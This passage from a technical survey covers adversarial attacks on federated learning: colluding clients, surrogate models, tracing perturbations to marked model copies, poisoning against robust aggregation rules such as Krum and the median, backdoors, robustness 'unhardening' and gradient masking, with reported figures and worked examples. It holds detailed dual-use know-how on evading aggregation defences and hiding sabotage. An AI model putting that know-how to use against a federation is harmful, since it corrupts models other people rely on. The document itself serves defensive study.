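Someone who controls several clients can compare their models and keep only perturbations that work on all of them. With 40 clients on MNIST, *ARMOR* reports an average transfer rate of 19.47%, but about 45% of the examples fooled at most 10% of the other clients, while a quarter fooled more than 30%. *ARMOR* argues that a lone attacker can't tell which examples transfer well, but a second client's model would help.

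Suppose 45% of examples each fool 5% of clients, 30% fool 20%, and 25% fool 45%, which roughly matches those results. A random example then fools a new client 19.5% of the time. If the attacker keeps only examples that also fool a second copy, this rises to 33%, and if they must fool a third copy as well, it rises to 40%. The calculation assumes that clients are independent and that the attacker doesn't improve the perturbations, so a careful group could do better.

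Kim and colleagues tested collusion by choosing three clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution, and averaging the perturbations they made for the same image. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often as more clients joined, but pFedDef stayed robust. This is a fairly weak test because perturbations in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Three perturbations of equal length at right angles to each other average to only 58% of that length. A stronger test would add up the three models' losses, compute each PGD step from the total, and use the full perturbation budget.

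Zhang and colleagues came closer to this. They gave the colluders full knowledge of their own copies, attacked the average of the copies' outputs, and kept only examples that fooled every copy. Success against a new copy rose gradually with the number of colluders, and the watermark detector still helped. But their attack, DeepFool, is also designed to find a minimal perturbation, so the result may not hold for PGD.

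### Attackers who train their own surrogate

A disguised client can ignore the copy it receives and train a surrogate on its own data. Giving clients different copies offers little protection if the copies all share the underlying model's weaknesses. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an outsider with a separately trained FedAvg model and no component of the victim's model reduced FedEM's accuracy to 0.21. The same outsider reduced pFedDef's accuracy only to 0.62, close to its clean accuracy. Adversarial training accounts for most of that difference, and the outsider's surrogate had no such training.

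None of these defences has been tested against the kind of surrogate Li and colleagues used, which was trained on a few clients' images. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the training data, but a federated client owns part of it. An evaluator could train ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates on the data of one, five and ten clients, then use them to attack a sample of the altered copies with full-budget PGD. The evaluator should also run this test with the last model that all clients shared. If adversarial examples from any of these models fool the copies about as often as they fool an unaltered model, altering the copies has achieved little.

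### Tracing an example to the copy that produced it

Distinct copies can also help an operator investigate an attack, because a perturbation may carry traces of the model used to make it. In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) mark each copy with a random mask. As Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) explain in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, the mask makes a copy ignore a secret set of pixels. Changing those pixels doesn't affect the copy's loss, so an attack on that copy leaves them nearly unchanged.

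The operator subtracts the original image from the adversarial one to get the perturbation $\delta$, then scores each copy $j$ by the average size of the change under its mask $M_j$:

$$s_j=\frac{\sum_i M_{j,i}\,|\delta_i|}{\sum_i M_{j,i}}$$

$M_{j,i}$ is 1 where copy $j$ ignores a value and 0 elsewhere. The copy with the lowest score is the likely source. Only the network's first layers need retraining for each copy. This version needs the original image, which an operator may not have, but Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that works without it.

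Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, add a small network called a tracer to each copy:

$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha T_i(x)$$

All copies share the classifier $C$, but each has its own tracer $T_i$. The tracer's output changes easily when the input changes, so an attack tends to exploit the tracer. To find the source, the operator runs the adversarial example through every copy. The likely source is the copy whose tracer most strongly favours the wrong class over the probable correct one.

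With five copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, this method identified the source of 95.9% to 98.0% of examples, depending on the attack, compared with 20% for guessing. The tracer lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Examples that fool other copies matter more to an investigator, since those do the damage. For HopSkipJump, 108 of 1,000 examples transferred, and the method traced 75% of them. For QEBA, another attack that uses only the model's answers, 342 transferred, and it traced 94%.

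### When tracing fails

Two colluding clients reduced Fang and colleagues' tracing accuracy from 98.0% to 50.0%. In a test with six copies, training the shared classifier separately for each copy, so that the copies' gradients pointed in different directions, raised accuracy back to 97.5%. A federation would need to train a different classifier for every client, which would take a lot of computation.

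Hu and colleagues instead choose the masks so that every group of colluders, up to a set size, has a different set of pixels that all its members ignore. If the group averages its perturbations, only those pixels should stay nearly unchanged. To identify the group, the operator has to know how many clients colluded and compare every possible group of that size, which means 161,700 groups for three colluders among 100 clients.

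Mistakes also become more likely in large federations, even when there is only one attacker. Fang and colleagues' accuracy was still above 96% with ten copies, the most they tried. If every added copy brought the same independent chance of a mistake, accuracy would fall from 96% at ten copies to about 64% at 100 and 1% at 1,000. The real decline would probably be slower, because the same difficult examples would cause many of the mistakes. Fang and colleagues' basic way of making tracers also allows only 90 different copies for a ten-class task, though they suggest a way to extend it.

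The tracing methods assume that clients can't read their copies' weights. A client that can read them can remove the tracer and attack the classifier alone, or find the masked pixels and change them at random. Hiding the weights doesn't help if the client makes its adversarial examples on a surrogate trained on its own data, because the perturbation then has no connection to the marked copy. The same is true if it uses a model saved before the server added the marks.

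In those cases the methods can identify an innocent client as the attacker, because they always select the best-scoring copy, even when none produced the example. A correct trace can also lead to the wrong person if an attacker used malware to take over someone else's device. An operator can reduce false accusations by running the method on examples from surrogates and earlier models, then setting a minimum score that these examples rarely reach. For the masks, a lower score is stronger evidence, so the operator would set a maximum instead.

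## Poisoning and robust aggregation under realistic participation

A client can also attack during training by sending corrupted updates that look ordinary. An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor takes effect only on inputs that carry a trigger. Poisoning can also remove a model's resistance to adversarial examples. Unlike a disguised client, a poisoner has to get its updates past the server's rule for combining them.

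Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client that knows the other updates can make a weighted average equal any value it chooses. For example, if four honest clients' values for one model weight add up to 1.4, a fifth client can make the plain average −10 by sending −51.4.

### Combining five updates

Suppose a model has only two weights, and five clients send these updates. Client E is malicious.

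| Client | First weight | Second weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| E | −4.0 | 5.0 | 74.06 |

Robust aggregation rules limit E's influence in different ways:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It drops the highest and lowest values, here one of each, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed this rule and the median.
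- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps just one. If the server expects up to $f$ malicious clients among $n$, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, and the lowest score wins. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, B's nearest neighbours are A and D, at squared distances of 0.05 and 0.10.
- Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a set limit, then averages as usual. With a limit of 1, E's update shrinks to about (−0.62, 0.78) and the others stay as they are.

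| Rule | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four honest clients | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average of all five | −0.52 | 1.40 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Krum | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Norm bounding | 0.16 | 0.56 |

A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

### How many malicious clients each rule tolerates

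| Rule | Condition | Of 5 clients | Of 10 | Of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Krum, original | $2f+2<n$ | 1 | 3 | 48 |
| Krum, adapted | $f<n/2$ | 2 | 4 | 49 |
| Median | $f<n/2$ | 2 | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $f$ at most the number dropped at each end | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 49 |

The adapted version, described in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), changes how many distant updates the score ignores.

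These limits provide less protection than they seem to. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest client's value, but the honest average is +0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest.

Krum's original guarantee also requires honest clients to agree closely. If $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ the number of weights and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ the typical length of the error in an honest client's estimate, the proof needs

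$$\lVert g\rVert > \eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,\qquad \eta^2=2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

The gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical error with five clients and one attacker, and more than 36 times as long with 100 clients and 20 attackers. Gradients usually shrink as training converges, so the condition is hardest to meet near the end.

### Honest clients that look like outliers

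Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates all come from the same distribution, but heterogeneous data violate this assumption. Suppose four clients photograph dogs and one photographs food. The dog photographers might send 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for a weight that helps to recognise food, while the food photographer sends 2.0. The average is 0.48 but the median is 0.1, so using the median suppresses the food photographer's update, much as it did client E's.

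Differences between honest clients also give an attacker room to hide. For a version of Krum that tolerates $f<n/2$, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) limits the squared error to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean, where

$$\kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

With 20 malicious clients among 100, $\kappa$ is 8. This bound allows a larger error when the honest updates are more spread out. The median and trimmed mean have a further weakness in large models. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), their worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ if we assume only that the variation between honest gradients is limited. For a ResNet50 with 23.5 million weights, that factor is about 4,800, though typical errors may be far smaller.

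Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, which is unsurprising because it uses just one client's update per round.

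Robust aggregation rules may not stop a backdoor. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a backdoor attack on heterogeneous data, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 68.2% of triggered images under plain averaging, but on 95.0% under the trimmed mean and 93.0% under the median. On MNIST, the same two rules cut its success from 95.0% to about 1%, so a rule that works on handwritten digits may fail on photographs.

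### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. In a simple version, clients A and B agree on a secret random number, say 70. A adds 70 to its value of 0.1, and B subtracts 70 from its value of 0.3. The server receives 70.1 and −69.7. It can't work out either original value from these numbers, but they still add up to 0.4. Every pair of clients does the same for every weight.

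This protects honest clients' privacy, but it also hides client E. The server sees only totals of −2.6 and 7.0, so it can't sort values for a median or measure distances for Krum. Norm bounding is a little easier to apply because clients can shrink their own updates, but a malicious client would skip that step unless the protocol makes it prove that its hidden update is within the bound.

One compromise is to add up updates securely within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Each malicious client then spoils its whole group's average. If 100 clients form ten random groups and five clients are malicious, they will spoil about four of the ten averages, which is more than the original Krum tolerates.

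### Attacks that get past the rules

A poisoned update doesn't have to be extreme. If client E had sent (0.2, 0.35) instead, its Krum score would have been 0.045, the lowest of the five, and Krum would have chosen it. The harm in one round is small, but it can build up if Krum keeps choosing the attacker's updates.

In 2020, Minghong Fang, Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues showed how much an attacker gains by tailoring updates to the server's aggregation rule. (They are not the Fang and colleagues who traced adversarial examples to marked copies.) Later attacks need less knowledge. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested malicious clients that don't communicate with each other or know the server's rule. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the stronger variant of their attack removed when 20% of clients were malicious.

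| Defence | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | EMNIST, 50,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.54 | 60.93 |
| Median | 26.12 | 14.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.22 | 21.11 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.93 | 15.56 |
| FLAME | 67.53 | 68.00 |
| FLTrust | 8.77 | 1.81 |

EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, and the server picked 500 of the 50,000 clients in each round. FLAME is a defence designed against backdoors. The 2020 attack was still competitive on CIFAR-10. The median lost 34.56 points under it, about a third more than under the new attack, and the trimmed mean lost 52.40, only slightly more than under the new attack.

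FLTrust held up best because its server computes an update from a small trusted dataset and compares the clients' updates with it. But the trusted data must resemble the clients' data. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the class mix of the trusted data on a shopping dataset, accuracy fell from 73.91% to 61.9%. They recommend FLTrust where an operator can collect such data, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

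### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that tests like these assume far too many malicious clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% malicious clients would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and change its updates.

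At those shares, plain averaging survived in their experiments with large federations. The table gives the global model's accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Corrupted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

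A loss of nine or ten points of accuracy from 0.01% of clients may be harmful. These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different ones for FEMNIST, a loss of about two points from corrupted updates and five from corrupted data. Defences that need little computation removed most of the damage. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

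Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough for real systems. Their experiments don't resolve the disagreement, because the two groups test very different attackers. In a federation of 50,000 clients, 20% is 10,000 clients and 0.01% is five. An attack is easier to run when malicious clients don't need to communicate, but the attacker still has to infect the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so buying 20% of a million clients would cost about $5 million, before any work on the software. Mouri and colleagues reply that malware could spread to that many devices on its own.

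They also omit plain norm bounding from their list of defences, although it is the one Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. A direct test would run the 2026 attack against norm bounding with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of clients malicious.

Small federations need separate treatment because one dishonest hospital among ten is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider corrupted updates unlikely in these federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. This argument is about incentives, so an operator has to judge whether it holds for its own members.

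### The chance of being picked

Shejwalkar and colleagues credit random client selection for much of large federations' resistance to poisoning. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about 0.5% of rounds include a malicious client. But they mention that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, and then the figure is 39%. Plain averaging gets riskier as the server picks more clients per round, because one unbounded update is enough to ruin the model.

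Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, make a similar argument about a smaller federation. Suppose a server picks ten of 100 clients each round, and an attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round. If a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, the chance of that is about

$$\Pr(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

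The result is 98.9% for $p=0.70$ and 99.1% for $p=0.71$, so an attacker who wants 99% certainty needs 71 malicious clients. The formula allows the server to pick the same client twice. If the ten selected clients must all be different, the attacker needs 69.

The original Krum tolerates at most three malicious clients out of ten, one fewer than the four considered here, so the same calculation also shows how often an attacker would exceed Krum's limit.

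| Malicious clients among 100 | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 69 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Requiring 99% certainty in a given round overstates the attacker's difficulty. With ten malicious clients, at least four would take part in about 16 of 2,000 rounds, and an attack that needs only one would be possible in two rounds out of three. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds in a row has a chance of one in 100,000. That is correct if one particular client must take part in all five rounds, but if any of the ten malicious clients will do in each round, the chance for a given run of five is about 13%.

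### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

Chen and colleagues then measured how backdoor attacks perform when malicious clients are selected in the same way as honest ones. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and selected ten per round. The six datasets were CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST for images, AGNews and IMDB for text, and Purchase100 and Texas100 (hospital records) for tabular data. Training took 2,000 rounds for the image datasets and 500 for the others, with plain averaging and no defence.

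The study compared an ideal setting with a practical one. The ideal setting had evenly divided data, identical devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the data were heterogeneous (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.9$), some devices did less training and some uploads failed. FEMNIST kept its original division among writers in both settings. The study averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training instead of reporting only the final value. It also measured how much the success rate fluctuated and how accurate the model stayed on ordinary inputs.

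In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results varied much more, and adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker. On Texas100, one of the four attacks tested stayed effective while the other three did much worse. On Purchase100, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. Chen and colleagues show these results in graphs, without a table of success rates.

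Realistic participation therefore makes backdoors less reliable but still dangerous. The study changed the data, devices and connections together, so it can't show which condition matters most. It doesn't report the attacks' detailed settings, so poor tuning could explain some of the failures. Its software includes untargeted attacks, but the paper reports no results for them, so it has little bearing on the dispute between Mouri and Shejwalkar.

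### What industrial platforms offer

Few companies seem to provide robust aggregation. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms for federated learning, and only two, from IBM and Alibaba, include rules such as Krum. Among five academic platforms, only Flower does. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the defences being hard to implement and computationally demanding, and to some needing extra infrastructure. Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 clients, while norm bounding computes only the length of each client's update.

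Four of the nine industrial platforms list secure aggregation, and three others list different cryptographic methods that can also hide updates. IBM's platform lists both Krum and secure aggregation, but an operator can't simply switch on both, because standard Krum needs access to each individual update, which secure aggregation hides.

### Tracing poisoners after an attack

If a backdoor gets through, the operator may still be able to find out who planted it. Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, starts from one input that the finished model misclassified because of the backdoor:

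1. During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates at regular checkpoints, by default every tenth round.
2. After the attack, it estimates how much each client's updates pushed the model toward the wrong answer.
3. It repeats the estimate with a harmless input, such as random noise, paired with the same wrong answer.
4. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores and looks for groups that influenced the triggered input much more than the harmless one.

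For input $x$ and wrong answer $y$, client $i$'s score is

$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)},$$

where $w_t$ is the saved model, $g_t^{(i)}$ the client's update and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate. The sum covers the checkpoints in which the client took part. A positive score means that the updates made the wrong answer more likely.

Including the harmless input keeps the method from flagging honest clients whose data contain many examples of the attacker's chosen class. If that class is "bird", an honest birdwatcher's update pushes the model toward answering "bird" on both the triggered and the harmless input. Suppose 20 malicious clients each score 4 on the triggered input and 1 on the harmless one, while ten birdwatchers each score 3 and 6. The ratio of harmless to triggered score is 0.25 for the malicious clients and 2 for the birdwatchers. The threshold is the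 ratio of the total scores across both groups, 80/110 or about 0.73, so the method flags only the malicious clients, whose ratio falls below it.

Jia and colleagues tested the method with three backdoor attacks on five datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. It classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly in every case. At worst, it missed 12.5% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest ones. It also worked when the server picked only a tenth of the clients each round, though in that test the server saved every round. After the operator retrained one CIFAR-10 model without the flagged clients, the backdoor's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%.

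An attacker can hide by poisoning less often, but this weakens the backdoor. When malicious clients attacked in a random fifth of rounds, the method missed 35% of them and the backdoor succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 68.2% when they attacked in every round.

Storage is manageable for small models. With 100 clients and 150 checkpoints, the small CIFAR-10 network took 15.22 GB, but a ResNet50 would take about 1.4 TB. Secure aggregation is a bigger obstacle because it hides the individual updates the server needs. The method also fails on untargeted attacks, because they have no special input for it to start from.

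Jia and colleagues' method is unsuitable for finding disguised clients. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses that honest training left in the model, so no client's updates are to blame. Yet the method flags at least one group whenever any group has a positive average score, because the lowest ratio cannot exceed the combined one. Honest clients with many examples of the wrong class would be likely suspects. Jia and colleagues offer a preliminary check that recognised 96% of backdoor inputs and 98% of other misclassified inputs, but they don't report testing it on adversarial examples. An operator should run that test before using the method to accuse anyone.

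### Requests to unlearn data

A client may also attack through unlearning, a process in which some federations let clients ask the server to remove the influence of their data from the model. *BadFU* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays inactive during training and takes effect only after the server grants such a request. A server that checks updates during training but accepts unlearning requests automatically could miss this backdoor. The operator should test the model for backdoors after each unlearning request, before sending it to clients.

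## Poisoning that removes a model's resistance to adversarial examples

Malicious clients can also poison the adversarial training meant to protect a model. They preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs but remove its resistance to adversarial examples, so that evasion attacks work after training. Kim and colleagues call this adversarial robustness unhardening in their October 2023 follow-up (revised June 2025) to their study of insiders.

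### Why ordinary accuracy checks miss the attack

Unhardening maximises the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, with one condition:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)\big]\le H$$

$H$ is a ceiling on the loss for clean inputs. Because the attacker preserves clean accuracy, an operator who tests only that is unlikely to notice the attack. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on backdoor defences, describes untargeted attacks as relatively easy to detect because they lower accuracy on clean data. Unhardening is an exception, since it weakens the model's resistance to adversarial examples on all inputs without lowering clean accuracy.

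Kim and colleagues first tested a single malicious client that tried to replace the hardened global model in one round, while the server used plain averaging. They used 40 clients for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for Fake News. The later evasion attacks used ten-step PGD with full knowledge of the weights.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, hardened | Clean accuracy, after attack | Adversarial accuracy, hardened | Adversarial accuracy, after attack |
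|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.427 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| CelebA | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.516 | 0.001 |
| Fake News | 0.728 | 0.786 | 0.380 | 0.056 |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, which an operator might easily mistake for progress. On CIFAR-10, the model had only reverted to an ordinary one, since plain FedAvg without adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of 0.853. A sudden jump in clean accuracy during adversarial training is therefore a warning sign.

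In this test, the attacker started with a ready-made fragile model, which Kim and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They then showed that one to five clients can derive such a model within about ten rounds from the global model they receive. Smaller groups produce models with lower clean accuracy, so a lone attacker would be somewhat easier to notice than the table suggests.

### Trimmed mean and median against the attack

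Both robust aggregation rules stopped the one-round attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy was 0.423 with the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values for each weight, and 0.416 with the median, compared with 0.427 without an attack.

Kim and colleagues then had several clients weaken the model gradually, starting after 150 rounds of honest training. When they blended a hardened model with an ordinary one in different proportions, robustness fell smoothly and clean accuracy stayed high, so an operator would see no sudden drop. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of attack, for the trimmed mean and a hybrid defence described below. Clean accuracy stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 throughout. The second column is for the case where all 40 clients take part in every round.

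| Malicious clients | Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.121 | 0.237 |

Every row has more malicious clients than values dropped at each end, which is more than the trimmed mean can tolerate. The one-round test was within that limit, with one attacker and two values dropped at each end. Comparing the two tests therefore can't show whether the gradual attack succeeded because it was gradual or because there were too many attackers. Running it with five malicious clients and six values dropped at each end would help separate these explanations. The attack was also gentler in the second and fourth rows, so more trimming may not explain the better results there.

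Keeping the number of malicious clients within a rule's tolerance may not be enough, though. *FAT* tested a variant of the trimmed mean on MNIST with 24 malicious clients out of 51, the most it is designed to resist. A general attack meant to disrupt training cut adversarial accuracy from 92.82% to 46.20% at best, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.03% to 93.98%. Bulyan, which filters updates with Krum before trimming, kept adversarial accuracy at 79.01%, but it was tested against only 12 malicious clients because it tolerates fewer.

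The median did much better against the gradual attack. It failed only when more than 20 of the 40 clients were malicious, although smaller groups of malicious clients still reduced robustness slightly. This matches the median's theoretical limit of half the clients.

However, the median can lose robustness without any attacker. Kim and colleagues compared a federation in which every client perturbed 40% of its images with one in which only 15 of the 40 clients could make adversarial examples, keeping the total number of perturbed images about the same. In the second federation, robustness was 14% lower with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median. A likely reason is that the other 25 clients, though honest, trained only on clean images, and the median tends to stay close to the majority's updates. If so, devices too weak for adversarial training pull the model in the same direction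 as an attacker would. An operator who uses the median should make sure that most clients in each round train adversarially.

### Using the median for only some layers

The hybrid defence takes the median for five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the rest. Kim and colleagues chose the five layers in which hardened and ordinary models differed most. When they replaced those layers of a hardened CIFAR-10 model with layers from an ordinary one, adversarial accuracy fell from 0.427 to 0.083.

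They conclude that a few layers hold most of the robustness. The CIFAR-10 result only weakly supports this, because clean accuracy also fell, from 0.805 to 0.572, so the swap damaged the model generally. The CelebA result is better evidence, because adversarial accuracy fell from 0.516 to 0.101 while clean accuracy fell only from 0.809 to 0.766. A control that swapped five other layers would have helped.

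The hybrid beat the trimmed mean in all four settings, but its best result, 0.237, is little more than half the model's robustness before the attack. Kim and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who know which layers the median protects.

They don't use the median everywhere because they believe it exposes clients' updates, while they class the trimmed mean as private. But both rules need the individual updates, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation. An operator who can run the hybrid can also run the full median, which protected the model better in these tests. The hybrid would make more sense if it preserved accuracy better on heterogeneous data, but they didn't measure that.

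### Clients that can only corrupt their data

Some malicious clients can alter their training data but not the software that computes updates. Two studies of centralised training suggest these clients would need a large share of the data to remove a model's robustness.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, slightly changed every CIFAR-10 training image to strengthen its non-robust features. With ordinary adversarial training, these changes raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%. The effect shrank quickly as the share of altered images fell. Accuracy against 20-step PGD was 37.61% with every image altered, 46.98% with 60% altered, and 50.56% with 20% altered, which is almost the same as the 50.63% with none altered.

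Training with a larger perturbation budget also restored the lost robustness. If the attacker can move a training image by at most $\varepsilon$, and a later evasion attack can move the original by at most $\varepsilon$, the two resulting images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Training against perturbations of $2\varepsilon$ therefore covers every such case. In practice, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 14/255 was enough to bring accuracy against AutoAttack back to 48.63%, with a clean accuracy of 80.00%.

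In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) altered data to make models sensitive to any small change, including random noise. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise lowered a normal VGG16's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.80 and the poisoned model's from 0.75 to 0.45. Testing with random noise can therefore detect this kind of damage with little compute, but it may not reveal unhardening, because ordinary models can be fairly resistant to random noise and still fail against PGD. When only 20% of the images were altered, the poisoned model was slightly harder to fool than the normal one in two of three attacks.

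Neither study used federated learning. A client's altered images might have more influence there, for example if the server selects few clients per round.

### Models that only look robust

Running PGD on the global model would reveal the damage from the attacks described so far. An attacker can avoid this through gradient masking, which makes the model look robust under PGD while leaving it easy to fool. One way is to make the model's gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it fails to find the harmful perturbations that still exist.

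*FAT* described such an attack on Krum. Because Krum keeps only one update per round, the attacker needs just one malicious update to be chosen. On MNIST, the resulting model had an adversarial accuracy of 81.99% under standard PGD, almost the same as an honestly trained model under Krum. Under an attack that restored the masked gradients, its accuracy was 0.29%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 67.41% and 4.19%. Clean accuracy fell by nine points on MNIST and eight on Fashion-MNIST, so a careful operator could have noticed a problem.

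The group's next study, *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* by Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), considered a stronger attacker. Of the 500 clients, 175 were malicious, and each round the server picked five clients and took the median of their updates. The attackers waited until training had nearly converged and the server had picked at least three of them in the same round, enough to control the median. They then installed either a model with masked gradients or one with a backdoor whose trigger fit within the perturbation budget.

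Zizzo and colleagues used certification to find the hidden weakness. Their method follows the whole set of allowed inputs through the network and computes limits on the output scores. Unlike randomised smoothing, it needs no random noise. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by $2x_1-x_2$, with inputs of $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$. The lead is 0.9. If each input can move by 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most 0.3, so no allowed perturbation can change the answer. If each can move by 0.4, the lead could fall to −0.3, and the method gives no certificate. In a deep network, the computed limits are usually wider than the true ones, so a safe image may still get no certificate.

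Zizzo and colleagues measured certified accuracy, which is the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate. They also measured certified loss, which for each image is the largest lead a wrong class could have over the correct one within the computed limits, or zero if no wrong class can lead. In the small example, movements of 0.1 give a certified loss of zero, and movements of 0.4 give a loss of 0.3.

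The table compares the sabotaged models with honestly trained ones. The small certification budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The full budget, also used for PGD, was 0.25 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy, small budget | Certified loss, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 33 |
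| MNIST | Masked gradients | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 44,000 |
| MNIST | Backdoor | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 202 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60% | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Masked gradients | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41% | 15,000 |

Three of the four sabotaged models did better under PGD than the honest ones, so an operator who chose models by that test would have preferred them. Certification distinguished all four from the honest models, but it did not prove the honest models safe. At the full budget, the honest models also had zero certified accuracy, and only the loss differed between the two groups. A low certified accuracy is therefore suspicious only in comparison with an earlier model that the operator trusts.

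### An attacker who knows the certification images

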